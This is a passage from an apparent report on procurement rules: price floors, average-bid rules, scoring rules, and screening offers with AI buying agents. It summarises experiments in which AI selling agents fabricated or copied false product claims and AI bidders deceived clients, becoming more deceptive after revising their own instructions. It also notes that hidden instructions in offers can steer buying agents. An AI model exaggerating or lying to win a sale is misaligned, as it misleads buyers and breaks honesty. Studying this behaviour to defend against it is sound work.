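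In an example from Lopomo and colleagues, two sellers have costs between 0 and 1, and a product that costs *c* is worth 4*c* − 2*c*² to the buyer. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.34 to the value, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.06, so the lowest-cost products offer the buyer the least value beyond their cost. With a price floor of *p*, the buyer's expected gain is 1/3 + *p*³(1 − *p*)/3. This peaks at about 0.37 with a floor of 0.75, compared with 0.33 for either an auction without a floor or a pure lottery. Lopomo and colleagues also show that when quality is a concern, extra bidders can leave the buyer worse off in a standard auction but make it better off under the best floor.

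A floor helps when the problem lies with the cheapest sellers, but sometimes it lies elsewhere. Zhang's more general rule, the bid-restricted auction, lets the buyer forbid any range of bids. Zhang's example again has two sellers, with amounts multiplied by 100 here and given in euros. Costs lie between €0 and €100, and a machine that costs more to make lasts longer. A machine that costs €0 to make is worth €75 to the buyer, one that costs €34.60 is worth €102, and one that costs €100 is worth €303. Extra reliability therefore adds the most value at the top of the range, where competing on price does harm. The buyer accepts only bids from €0 to €34.60 and bids of exactly €100, so a seller whose cost falls in the gap has to bid €100.

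| Costs of the two sellers | Bids | Who wins | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 and €30 | €20 and €30 | The €20 seller | €30 |
| €20 and €60 | €20 and €100 | The €20 seller | €67.30 |
| €60 and €80 | €100 and €100 | Either, by lot | €100 |

The payment is €67.30, halfway between €34.60 and €100, rather than the second-lowest bid of €100. This stops sellers from bidding below €34.60 to avoid the lottery. If a seller with costs of €60 matches its rival's bid of €100, it has an even chance of a €40 profit, worth €20 on average. If it bid €34 and still received €100, it would make €40 for certain. At €67.30 it would make only €7.30, so it stays at €100.

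The buyer gains €44.80 on average, compared with €41.30 from a standard auction and €39.40 from a lottery. No floor would improve on the standard auction in this example. An improvement of about 8% over the standard auction is worth having on a large contract. But to find the right gap, the buyer needs to know how costs are distributed and how fast value rises with quality, and few buyers know either precisely.

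Floors and gaps are also weak against gaming because they don't reject anybody. Suppose A's machine costs its supplier €150 to make, and the authority sets a floor of €290. A's supplier bids €290, ties with B and wins half the time. Its profit on a winning bid rises from €30 to €140 a machine, so its expected profit more than doubles, to €70. In the basic models, each seller's quality is fixed, so nobody responds by designing an empty machine, but a supplier that could choose what to offer would have a strong incentive to do so.

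### Average-bid rules

Some buyers use a formula to reject very low prices. Under an average-bid rule, the bidder closest to some average of all the bids wins. Italy has used an elaborate version for public works, in which firms bid a discount on the reserve price, which is the most the buyer will pay.

Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 26 and 40%. The buyer sets aside the highest and lowest tenth of the bids, here 40% and 10%, and averages the rest, which gives 19%. It then averages the remaining discounts above 19%, which gives 22.7%. The contract goes to the firm with the highest discount below 22.7%, which is the one that offered 22%. The buyer eliminates the 26% and 40% bids without checking whether those firms could have done the work.

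Firms soon learn to bid what they expect other firms to bid. In one model of the Italian rule, the only equilibrium without collusion has every firm offering no discount, so the winner is chosen at random and paid the highest price. The rule also encourages cartels, since a group of firms that coordinates its bids can move the average. In Turin, nearly all bids clustered around a discount of 18%, and about 95 firms were accused in a court case there of forming eight cartels.

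*When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction* shows that an average-bid rule still beats a lowest-price award when some firms lose less than others by defaulting, most of the cost is common to all bidders, and a winner's bankruptcy would cost the buyer a great deal.

In Italy, the lowest price now wins if few firms bid, and an average-bid rule applies if many do. Stähler and Tulli (2026), in *The Costs and Benefits of Mediocrity*, model a mixture of the two rules. In their model, costs may turn out higher than expected after the award, and the winner either absorbs the loss or abandons the job. When the average-bid rule applies more often, firms compete less and have larger margins, so more of them would finish the work. But bids and payments also rise. In a simulation based on the Italian system, compliance improved only a little, not enough to make up for the higher cost.

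Bigger margins help a builder who means to finish but runs out of money, but they wouldn't change what A's supplier delivers, because it can already deliver everything it promised at a profit. If the authority announced an average-bid rule, A's supplier would offer the same €180 machine for about €290.

### What the lowest price did in Turin

The best evidence on switching to the lowest price comes from two authorities that gave up the average-bid rule. In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2014) compared their contracts before and after the change, using similar authorities that kept the old rule as a comparison group. At the time, Italian law required the average-bid rule for works contracts below about €5 million. After the collusion case, the Municipality of Turin moved to the lowest price in January 2003, and the County of Turin followed two months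 later. The central government challenged the change in court, which deterred other authorities from switching.

*Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013), the full version, covers simple works, mostly on roads, worth between €300,000 and €5 million in five northern regions. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in Turin than in the comparison group. The ranges come from different choices of comparison group and control variables.

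| Outcome | Municipality of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the reserve price | +12 to +14 points | +8 to +9 points |
| Cost overrun, as a share of the reserve price | +4 to +7 points | 0 to +2 points, not significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | +19 to +39 points | +8 to +13 points, not significant |
| Days between opening the bids and award | +24 to +34 | +35 to +59 |

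The municipality got much lower prices and then lost between a third and a half of the saving to overruns. (The paper's abstract puts the loss at half or more.) Both the municipality and the county still saved money overall. Decarolis estimates that the final cost of a project fell by about 8% of the reserve price, or €80,000 to €100,000.

Decarolis links the difference between the two authorities to how carefully they screened bids, which he measures by the days they took to award. An authority can ask the lowest bidder to justify an abnormally low offer, one so low that the authority doubts the firm can perform as promised. In a later set of Italian lowest-price auctions, authorities rejected the lowest bid as abnormally low about 10% of the time. Screening prevented performance from getting worse, but it cut the initial saving by about a third, because firms bid less aggressively when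 they expect a check. The direct cost was small, since two engineers working for all of the longest estimated extra delay would cost about €19,000.

The number of days is a crude measure of screening, and the county had other reasons to be careful, such as a tighter budget. When Decarolis allowed each authority its own trend over time, the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant, and the municipality's price effect halved. The fall in prices is therefore the firmest result, and the effect of screening is less certain.

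The study's main limitation for understanding gaming is that Decarolis could not observe the quality of the finished work. A road finished on time and at the agreed price, but with too thin a surface, would count as a success, and so would Offer A. The study therefore probably understates how much a lowest-price award harms a buyer whose requirements have gaps.

An overrun also doesn't always mean that the buyer chose the wrong rule. Herweg and Schwarz argue in *Optimal Cost Overruns* that a buyer may do best to auction a standard design on price alone and renegotiate later if it turns out to need a better one. This works when suppliers' costs differ more for the better design than for the standard one. The final price will then often exceed the winning bid.

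When Italy later forced more authorities to use the lowest price, their average winning discount rose from 16% to 36%, but the average time to award rose from 30 days to 113. Small authorities complained that they had no engineers to do the screening, and in 2011 the government let them return to the average-bid rule. An AI agent that reads cost justifications could make screening affordable for such buyers, though the screening would still require someone who knows what a road or a purifier should cost.

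### Scoring rules

If quality can be measured, the buyer can pay for it directly. It publishes a scoring rule, a formula that combines price and quality into one score, and the offer with the best score wins. The economist Yeon-Koo Che showed in 1993 that this is the best possible procedure when suppliers differ only in how much quality costs them. The best formula gives quality a little less weight than it is worth to the buyer. The buyer then gets slightly less quality but pays less to suppliers who can produce it cheaply.

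Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, allow suppliers to differ in both their fixed costs and the cost of each extra unit of quality. The ideal procedure then becomes too complicated to use, but they find that a scoring rule can capture, on average, more than two thirds of its advantage over a simple efficient auction. Their model assumes that the contract can specify quality and that the supplier will deliver it.

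A scoring rule does not protect a buyer that scores the wrong number. Suppose the school authority drops its fixed minimum and values each cubic metre of clean air per hour at €1. An offer's score is the total value of its clean air minus its price.

| Offer | Rate used in the score | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rate as stated | 320 m³/h | €180 | 140 |
| B, rate as stated | 310 m³/h | €290 | 20 |
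| A, rate proven at 45 dB or less | 90 m³/h | €180 | −90 |
| B, rate proven at 45 dB or less | 310 m³/h | €290 | 20 |

With the stated rates, A wins by 120 points. Giving quality more weight widens A's lead, because A also has the higher stated rate. With the rates proven at the permitted noise level, B wins by 110 points, and it stays ahead as long as a cubic metre is worth more than 50 cents. The authority has to say in the formula itself that only the proven rate counts.

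A formula can also reward quality the buyer doesn't need. A €600 machine that quietly cleans 700 m³/h would score 100 and beat B, although a classroom needs only 300. The authority can prevent this by giving no credit above 300 m³/h, which lowers the big machine's score to −300 and B's to 10.

A buyer can discourage sellers from misstating values by cancelling the deal when the values they state don't hold up. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction for datasets in which the buyer compares the quality each seller reports with its own statistical estimate and voids the contract if the two don't match. These estimates are noisy, so the buyer has to allow a margin of error or it will punish honest sellers.

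Proof costs money, and who pays for it affects the bidding. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) studies quality that every bidder has to pay for before knowing whether it will win. The more bidders there are, the smaller each one's chance of recovering the money, and the less quality they offer. If ten purifier suppliers each had to commission a €5,000 test, they would spend €50,000 between them to compete for a contract worth €58,000. The authority would do better to rank the offers on stated values and ask only the leader for proof, moving on to the next offer if the leader fails.

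Some kinds of quality have no natural unit, so people have to judge them. Takahashi studied auctions in which reviewers mark design proposals and the lowest price per quality point wins. The reviewers disagreed substantially about the same proposal, and contractors said this uncertainty worried them. Buyers can also score a supplier's record. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini found in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016) that when an Italian utility did this, suppliers' compliance rose from 25% to 90% of audited items.

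### Negotiating instead

A buyer that talks to suppliers can ask A's what its machine cleans at 44 dB, and a true answer would settle the matter.

Auctions stifle such conversations. They may also perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available, as Bajari and colleagues conclude from Californian contracts. In Asker and Cantillon's simulations, by contrast, negotiation often did worse than even a simple efficient auction, because a buyer that deals with one supplier at a time gives up the pressure of competition.

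The two results rest on different assumptions. Asker and Cantillon leave out incomplete designs and later renegotiation, which are the problems that make negotiation useful. They also assume that a buyer who breaks off talks with a supplier can't go back to that supplier. When they let the buyer make one more offer after all the talks failed, negotiation could do much better. A buyer that can go back and forth between several suppliers keeps some competition while it learns about the product, and an AI agent can hold many of these conversations at once.

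Governments often prefer open auctions because they leave officials less room for favouritism. But *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* points out that rules removing discretion at the award often come with no check on performance, so a corrupt firm may instead pay a bribe later for a lenient inspection. A public buyer must also follow the criteria it has published, which limits how far it can improvise in negotiations.

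### Which rule suits which purchase

| Purchase | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Standard product, with a requirement that the buyer has searched for gaps and can check | Lowest price, with as many bidders as possible and a check on the winner before award |
| Measurable quality, where more of it is worth paying for | Scoring rule that counts only proven values and gives no credit beyond the need |
| Unverifiable quality, where better products are worth far more than they cost | Take-it-or-leave-it offers to suppliers the buyer has reason to trust |
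| Unverifiable quality, where only the cheapest products are a worry and suppliers can't easily change what they make | Price floor |
| Complex or unfinished design, with few able suppliers | Negotiation with several suppliers in parallel |
| Work where a winner's default would be disastrous and the buyer cannot screen bids | Average-bid rule, at a higher price and with a risk of cartels |

A bid-restricted auction can improve on a price floor if the buyer has good data on costs and quality, for instance from many similar purchases. The school authority doesn't need such a complex rule, because A no longer passes under the finished requirement. It can keep the lowest-price award, test the leading machine before signing, and buy B at €290.

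## Reading offers as claims that need evidence

The school authority's finished requirement excludes Offer A, but the agent checking the offers still has to find that out. A's supplier can send the same line as before, "320 m³/h, 44 dB", and let the agent assume that both figures hold at one fan setting. A bolder supplier can add "at the same setting" whether or not it is true. In both cases the agent's only evidence is the supplier's own statement, which took no effort to write.

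### Why a free claim proves little

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot check. It works well between people who want the same thing, such as friends agreeing where to meet, but a buyer can learn little from it in a tender, because every supplier wants the contract whatever its machine can do.

Suppose that 60% of purifier suppliers have a machine that is quiet at the full cleaning rate (another invented figure). Let *a* be the share of these suppliers who write that their machine is quiet, and *b* the share of all other suppliers who write the same. When the agent reads the claim, the chance that it is true is:

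0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*)

If every supplier makes the claim, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the chance is 60%, the same as before the agent read the offer. If half of the suppliers with loud machines don't make the claim, the chance rises to 75%. The claim is informative only to the extent that some suppliers who could gain by lying don't lie.

In theory, nothing stops suppliers from overstating what they offer. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model of conflict in which one side can send a free message before both sides act. All senders want the other side to cooperate, including those who never cooperate themselves, so the receiver learns nothing from the message. A sender who wants the same response whatever the truth has "transparent motives". Whitmeyer (2023) points out in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* that such a sender must be indifferent among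 all the messages it uses. For example, if writing "44 dB" won more contracts than writing "50 dB", no supplier would write "50 dB".

The result weakens when lying has a penalty. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, even a tiny difference in how much different senders lose by sending a message can make it partly informative. A statement that becomes part of a contract creates such a difference because it is riskier for a liar than for an honest supplier. Repeated dealings help too. In the model of *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a sender and a receiver who keep meeting can punish each other, so the sender can report truthfully while the receiver chooses a compromise between their interests. An authority that buys purifiers once a decade can't rely on repeated dealings to keep suppliers honest.

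### What selling agents did in a market for data tools

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested whether AI selling agents behave as the theory predicts. They built two markets, one for tools that fetch Amazon data and one for tools that fetch Instagram data. Each market had ten real tools from an online store and 360 questions, each asking for one fact about one product or account, such as a price or a follower count. Before any trading, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. In the Amazon market, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none. A buyer choosing tools at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, and a buyer that always chose well would have succeeded 98% of the time.

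Each of the ten tools had its own AI seller, which saw a real record of its tool's output, all ten current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The seller's instructions gave it one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and did not mention exaggeration or honesty. The buyers, the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions, which were at most 300 characters long and appeared in a new random order for each question. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions 19 times. Tang and colleagues repeated this with five seller models, using the same model for all ten sellers in a market.

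In all 20 markets, the sellers ended up claiming more kinds of data than the tools' vendors originally had. Under every model, the additions included data that the tool failed to return more than half the time. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation". The table shows the Amazon results over the last five rounds. "Contradicted claims" conflict with the output record the seller could see. Ranges cover the two buyer agents, and the best tool's share is averaged across them.

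| Who wrote the descriptions | Contradicted claims per description | Best tool's share of choices | Buyer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors, before the sellers acted | 0.5 | 63% | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 47% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 11% | 29–31% |

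Sellers from four of the models did buyers little harm because most of the data they added to their descriptions appeared in their own output record. The descriptions stayed distinct, and longer lists of mostly true features helped buyers match tools to questions. Across both platforms, buyer success ended above its starting level in 11 of these 16 markets and never fell by more than seven points. The best tool often lost customers, but they went to other tools that worked. The four useless or nearly useless tools on each platform received at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any of these markets.

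With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular descriptions, including the false parts. In one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to that of random choice, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

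One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could answer none of the 360 questions. As long as its seller described it accurately, no buyers chose it. When the seller copied the description of a product-data tool, buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and each time its sales stopped until it copied the product tools' descriptions again.

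The four restrained models sold in this same market. Lying would have been profitable for them too, so only their restraint kept *b* low in the formula above. A buyer can't rely on that restraint, because the supplier chooses the model and writes its instructions.

Those instructions can matter a great deal. In a shorter rerun on Amazon with Claude Code as the buyer, Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tools return. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyer success in rounds five to nine was 94% with the sentence and 41% without it, and the sentence reduced contradicted claims from 3.9 per description to 0.8. Telling sellers instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered success to 30%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, success was 92% or 93% under all three versions of the instructions. But a vendor may well leave out the helpful sentence, and in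 other experiments sellers fabricated claims despite instructions to be honest.

The experiment removes most of what a real buyer could use besides the text, such as suppliers' names, reputations and prices. It therefore measures what happens when an agent has only descriptions to go on, and agents should do better in real markets. Its strength is that it checks whether tools work by running them, instead of relying on a judge.

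### Bidders that learn from a lost bid

Service contracts leave more room for unsupported claims, because the supplier is promising work it has not yet done. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two AI bidders compete for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile with its true abilities, limitations, costs and timelines. The client picks a winner based only on what the bidders write. An AI auditor that has both private profiles then counts the deceptive claims.

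After a session, a bidder could review the exchange and its result, draw a lesson and rewrite its own instructions once. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among six models from 2025, under instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one deceptive claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |
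| Share of turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

Nearly all sessions contained deception from the start, so the rise in the share of deceptive turns is more informative than the rise in the share of deceptive sessions. Much of the deception was also deliberate. Ying and colleagues classified the intentions in the bidders' private reflections and found that Gemini-2.5-Pro had decided to deceive in 80% of turns.

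It is less clear that the bidders won more because they lied more. Some bidders were told to be honest when revising their instructions, and they also won more often. Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract under this guidance, although the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session. Revision may simply have made the bidders better at selling. However, dishonest strategies transferred better to new scenarios. When Qwen3-Max applied a strategy from one scenario to nine new ones, it won all of them with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honest one.

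GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played both the client and the auditor. A newer client might have noticed more or asked better questions, and an auditor can confuse enthusiasm with deception, although Ying and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators. The bidders also had no reputation to lose. The starting rates were very high, whereas most sellers in Toolflation showed restraint. Newer models might explain the difference, but so might the task or the way claims were checked, since one study relied on a judge and the other on recorded outputs. The direction of change is more useful to a buyer than the starting rates. If a supplier lets its selling agent learn from lost tenders, the agent may become more deceptive even if the supplier didn't ask for that.

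### How true sentences move a buying agent

A supplier can influence the agent without lying. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an agent chose one of eight products. They had an AI seller rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the tests, but in the rest it could increase market share substantially. A mousepad's share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was buying.

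Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects in money. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, the values were:

| Added sentence | Price increase it offsets |
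|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's card: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% |

The effect in the last row is remarkable because both sentences give the same return rate. If it carried over to purifiers, a supplier could charge about €355 for a machine identical to B and still win half the time against B at €290. The values varied widely between models. The expert recommendation offset 19.8% for GPT-4o but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Agents also took some account of relevance, since GPT-4o gave almost no weight to audio experts who recommended a coffee machine.

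A product's position in a list also affects whether agents choose it. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, Allouah and colleagues found that moving a product from the bottom right corner of the page to the middle of the top row made the agent about five times as likely to choose it. Telling agents to ignore position did little, and the effect persisted when they received a plain data list instead of a web page. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected the final choice mainly among agents set to a lower reasoning effort, so a buyer can reduce the effect by paying for more reasoning. Names also influence agents. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models favoured some sources and shops over others when the content was the same, and that asking them to disregard the name mostly failed.

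These experiments gave agents little or no guidance on what the buyer needed, and most of the models tested are now old. An agent that must choose the cheapest offer that meets the requirements has less freedom, but it still has to judge from the text whether an offer meets them. A phrase like "quiet operation at classroom capacity" may lead it to pass a doubtful offer.

Telling an agent to ignore such influences doesn't work well, so it is safer to remove them. One agent can copy the measurable facts from each offer into a standard form, leaving out slogans and suppliers' names. A second agent then judges the forms more than once, in a new random order each time, and the buyer looks into any result that changes with the order. Using separate agents also limits the damage from instructions hidden in an offer, provided the first agent treats everything in the offer as data.

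### Never counting unknown as satisfied

A clean form still contains the supplier's own figures. Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026), a technical report on a language model for industrial purchasing, sets out a procedure for deciding which of them count. It has five steps:

1. Sort the request into hard constraints, which a product must meet, preferences, which only affect its rank, and unresolved fields, which the buyer has yet to settle. One customer asked for bolts in a size that implies a length of 35 mm and then wrote that they should be 50 mm long. The length is unresolved, so the system should ask instead of picking one.
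2. Write each hard constraint as a property, a comparison, a value and a unit, such as "noise, at most, 45, dB". Record whether the buyer stated the constraint or the system inferred it, and from what.
3. Collect evidence about each product and discard whatever is out of date, comes from an unacceptable source or concerns a different product. If two sources conflict, the one with the higher rank under rules set in advance prevails.
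4. Mark each constraint satisfied, violated or unknown for each product.
5. Rank by preference only the products that satisfy every hard constraint. For the others, look for the missing evidence, ask for it, or decline to choose.

The fourth step has a formal rule. Let *V*(*p*) be the valid evidence about product *p*, and let *z* be a hard constraint. Then *z* is:

- violated, if some item in *V*(*p*) contradicts *z*;
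- satisfied, if some item in *V*(*p*) supports *z* and none contradicts it;
- unknown, in all other cases.

A product is eligible only if it satisfies every hard constraint and no critical field of the request remains unresolved. An unsupported claim leaves a constraint unknown, however confidently the supplier makes it, and so does a certificate that has expired or was issued for last year's model.

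This strictness also gives good suppliers a reason to send proof. Tang and colleagues cite an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose that at the full cleaning rate D's machine makes 40 dB of noise, C's 42 dB, B's 44 dB and A's 62 dB (the figures for C and D are invented here). Suppliers can withhold a laboratory report but cannot fake one. D publishes its report because its machine is quieter than the average. The remaining three average about 49 dB, so C does better by publishing too. B and A then average 53 dB, so B also publishes, and the buyer can work out that A, the only silent supplier, has the loudest machine.

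The argument works only if claims are easy to prove and the buyer knows which figure to ask for. Tang and colleagues propose that the marketplace for data tools publish what each tool actually returned. Buyers of purifiers can use independent laboratory reports or test a machine themselves, while penalties based on complaints apply only after delivery.

### Offer A under the rule

At first, the authority's agent has only the suppliers' own statements, so no offer is eligible under the rule, and B is as unproven as A. As it could under a scoring rule, the agent can ask one supplier at a time for proof, starting with the cheapest.

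The outcome for A depends on the evidence and the wording of the constraints. The table leaves out the condition about 1,200 hours of use, which would need a separate report.

| Evidence | Original wording: at least 300 m³/h; at most 45 dB | Finished wording: both at one fan setting |
|---|---|---|
| A's own statement | Unknown | Unknown |
| A: one genuine certificate for 320 m³/h, another for 44 dB | Satisfied | Unknown |
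| A: a report on every fan setting | Open to argument | Violated |
| B: a report of 310 m³/h and 44 dB at one setting | Satisfied | Satisfied |

With the finished wording, A never becomes eligible. Its supplier can send a full report, which shows that no setting meets both limits, or send less and leave the constraint unknown.

Under the original wording, A passes with flawless evidence, because both certificates are genuine and nothing on file contradicts them. A full report might have protected the authority by putting the 62 dB reading on file, but that reading breaks the limit only if the limit applies at every setting, and the authority never wrote down whether it does. The supplier also has no reason to send a full report when two certificates are enough.

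The joint condition can be lost even after the authority has written it down. Alibaba's format gives each constraint a single property, so an agent could easily split "300 m³/h while making at most 45 dB" into one constraint on air and another on noise, which would bring back the original gap. The authority can prevent this by defining "cleaning rate at 45 dB or less" as a single property. This is the figure that put B ahead of A under the scoring rule.

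Alibaba has also published test results for turning requests into constraints, and they show frequent errors. On 4,747 complex purchasing requests, the specially trained model produced exactly the right structure 14.8% of the time and one with the right meaning 36.7% of the time. The same base model without the industrial training scored 11.9% and 31.5%. A buyer should therefore check the list of constraints against its own requirement before the agent applies it to any offer.

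The report does not test the complete system for deciding which products are eligible. Its trials with real customers come closest. When Alibaba added a step that standardised units and product terms before ranking, the number of enquiries in which suppliers' quotes met the hard constraints rose by 8.3%, but that trial did not include the rule on evidence. Nobody has yet measured how often the full procedure would admit an unsuitable product or reject a good one because its supplier's paperwork was out of date.

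## Finding offers that pass the requirements and miss the purpose

With two genuine certificates, Offer A passes even a strict check of the evidence under the requirement's original wording. The school authority has fixed that wording, but the requirements for its next purchase will have other gaps. It therefore needs a way to find offers that meet every requirement but miss the purpose, even when nobody knows where the gaps are.

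An agent can run six checks on the offers that have passed the requirements. For these, it needs to know the purpose of each requirement, which the authority has already written down. The table shows the checks applied to Offer A under the original wording of the requirements.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Result for Offer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate use | Values that don't hold together in the buyer's conditions | Conditions the agent doesn't know about | Nothing shows that 320 m³/h and 44 dB hold at one setting |
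| Compare offers | Facts that rivals state and this supplier leaves out | Facts that every supplier leaves out | The only offer without a fan setting |
| Compare prices | A missing part that would have cost money | A gamed offer priced like a good one | 39% below the median |
| Look for skewed item prices | A low total that depends on a wrong quantity | Contracts with a single price | Nothing to check |
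| Compute whole-life cost | Cheap products with expensive upkeep | Defects that don't appear on a bill | €1,080 over five years, against €640 for B |
| Ask one binding question | Whatever the question covers | Everything else | 62 dB at 320 m³/h, or no clear answer |

### Running the machine through a school day

The agent first lists the conditions in which the machine will be used. One machine has to run for hours during lessons, while the teacher is talking. The agent then notes the conditions under which the supplier measured each figure in the offer, and looks for a single state of the machine in which all the figures hold. Offer A gives two figures without conditions, so the agent can't tell whether both hold at once.

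Alibaba's procedure for industrial purchases treats sets of parts the same way. When a buyer needs a pump, the system has to verify the complete assembly even if every component looks plausible, because parts that each match the request may not work together.

A's supplier might reply that the school can use top speed during breaks. If the agent can find the figures for both speeds in the machine's manual, it can check whether that would be enough. With five hours of lessons at 90 m³/h and one hour of breaks at 320 m³/h, the machine would clean 770 m³ a day. A machine running at 300 m³/h throughout would clean 1,800 m³, including 1,500 m³ while the pupils were in the room.

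The result depends on how well the agent knows classrooms. An agent that assumes clean air won't notice that a filter will clog by half-term. An agent can also reject a good machine because it imagines conditions that never occur, such as a room with every window open in January.

### Looking for what one supplier leaves out

For this check, the agent makes a grid with a row for every fact any supplier has stated and a column for each offer, and looks for blanks. Suppose B, C and D all state the fan setting at which they measured the noise, but A doesn't. Suppliers with good figures have a reason to state them, so the blank is a mild sign that A's figure is bad.

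Most blanks mean nothing. If the grid compares four offers on 30 facts and each supplier leaves out a fifth of them, it has 24 blanks. The agent should follow up only on blanks that bear on the purpose, and expect some of those to come from small firms that write short offers.

Comparing offers is also useless when they all look alike, as they did in the data-tool market where AI sellers copied each other's descriptions. Human bidders can produce the same uniformity. *On the Competitive Effects of Screening in Procurement* (Pigoń and Seres, 2019) covers 363 Polish highway tenders from 2005 to 2018. About half of them scored promises about completion time and later repairs as well as price, and 95.7% of the non-price scores were the maximum. Nearly every bidder had promised whatever earned full marks, so a buyer comparing those promises would have learned almost nothing.

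### Prices that look too low

The median of the four purifier prices is €295, halfway between B's €290 and C's €300. A costs €180, which is 39% below the median. The average is a worse basis for comparison because A's low price reduces it to €272.50.

Public buyers have long compared prices in this way. For its *Hearing on Auctions and Tenders* (2015), the OECD surveyed 56 jurisdictions and received answers from 27. Almost all of the 27 had rules on abnormally low offers, and many compared a suspect price with the government's own cost estimate or with a statistic calculated from the other bids. Some said the rules were hard to apply and doubted that they identified the problematic bids.

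*Detection of anomalous bids in procurement auctions* (Conti and Naldi, 2008) describes two formulas for flagging unusually low bids. Spain treated a bid as anomalous if it was at least 10% below the average of all bids or, when there were only two bids, at least 25% below the other. Consip, Italy's public procurement agency, flagged a bid if its rebate, the amount by which it undercut the maximum price, was more than 20% above the average rebate.

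Under the Spanish formula, the threshold for the purifiers is 90% of €272.50, or about €245, so the authority would flag only A. The Italian formula is more erratic. Suppose A hasn't bid and the authority has set a maximum price of €350. B, C and D then offer rebates of €60, €50 and €30, which average €46.67. B's rebate is 29% above that average, so the authority would flag a good offer that costs only €10 less than the next one. If the maximum price were €500, it would flag none of the three bids.

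Conti and Naldi model honest prices as random draws from a normal distribution. On that assumption, with four honest bids, the Spanish formula flags at least one in about 4% of tenders if the standard deviation is 5% of the mean price, and in nearly half if it is 10%. They found that a screen based on the average performs better with more bidders and much worse when several bids are abnormally low. They recommend it only when avoiding a bad bid matters much more than the cost of investigating or wrongly rejecting good ones.

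A more basic weakness of these formulas for finding gamed offers is that they are meant to find firms that will lose money. Under a European Union definition that Conti and Naldi cite, an offer is abnormally low if its price seems to leave no room for a normal profit and the bidder can't explain the price. The usual suspicion is that the bidder has miscalculated, expects to renegotiate later, is desperate for work, or wants to drive out a rival. None of these applies to A's supplier, whose machine costs €150 to make (the figure used earlier for price floors), so it earns €30 on each sale. If asked to explain its price, the supplier could truthfully say that it uses an inexpensive fan.

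It is more useful to compare the price with the cost of a product that would serve the purpose. The authority estimated this cost at €290 when it searched its requirement for gaps. A's price is €110 lower, so the agent can look for €110 worth of missing hardware. Stähler and Tulli point out that investigating every potential bidder's costs would be prohibitively expensive for an agency. Estimating what one good machine should cost is much less work, and the authority has to do it only once per purchase.

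### How bidders get round a price formula

Firms adapt their bids to the formula the buyer announces. In a sample of Spanish construction auctions, Ballesteros-Pérez, Skitmore and colleagues found that bidders responded to the rules in significant and predictable ways. The rule for identifying abnormally low bids was among those likely to affect how aggressively firms bid and how closely their bids clustered.

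A's supplier can get past the Spanish formula most easily by charging more. A price of €265 raises the average to €293.75 and the threshold to just over €264, so A passes and still undercuts B by €25. The authority now pays €85 more for each machine, or €17,000 in all, and gets the same 90 m³/h during lessons.

A supplier can also move the average with other firms' bids. Suppose A's supplier stays at €180 and gets three friendly firms to bid €100 each. The average of the seven bids is then €198.57 and the threshold falls to €178.71, so A passes. The three firms can't justify their prices and drop out, leaving A as the cheapest offer. Using the median instead wouldn't help, because the median of these seven bids is A's own €180.

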